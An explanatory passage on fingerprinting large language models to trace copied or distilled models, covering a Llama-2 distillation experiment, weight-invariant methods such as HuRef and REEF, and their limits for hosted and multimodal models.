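In one experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model on 2,472 multiple-choice answers collected from Mistral-7B. The fine-tuned model's agreement with Mistral-7B on ordinary questions rose from 49% to 68%. Its AUC under TCF rose from 0.31 to 0.88, while under TRAP it stayed at 0.50. ProFLingo and ZeroPrint did worse than guessing.

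The change suggests that the student picked up some of Mistral's peculiarities from ordinary answers, but the evidence is weaker than the AUC implies. If Wu and colleagues used the same eight independent models as in their main Mistral test, an AUC of 0.88 for a single student means that it outscored seven of them. Any threshold low enough to detect the student would then also flag the eighth. The training questions also had the same format as the fingerprint, so a student trained on essays or code might pick up fewer of Mistral's peculiarities.

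### Reading the weights instead

When a suspect model's weights are public, the owner can examine them directly and avoid the problems of filters, temperature and hidden instructions. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reviews HuRef and REEF, among other methods. HuRef compares *invariants*, quantities that stay the same when someone rewrites the weights without changing what the model does. For example, if a network multiplies a signal by 2 and then by 3, a thief could change the weights to 4 and 1.5, but their product would still be 6. REEF compares the models' internal representations.

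Neither method works on a hosted service that returns only text. If a thief releases a derivative model openly, the owner can both compare its weights and query it, but if the thief only sells access, the owner can only query it. Like weight-based marks, weight comparisons should fail on extracted copies trained from scratch.

Even full access to a suspect model is not always enough to tell which company's model it came from. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* points out that many models that handle both images and text are built on the same language model, and that existing fingerprinting methods mainly examine that part. Two companies' models can therefore match just because they share a language model, so an owner has to fingerprint what it added, such as the parts that encode images and pass them to the language model.
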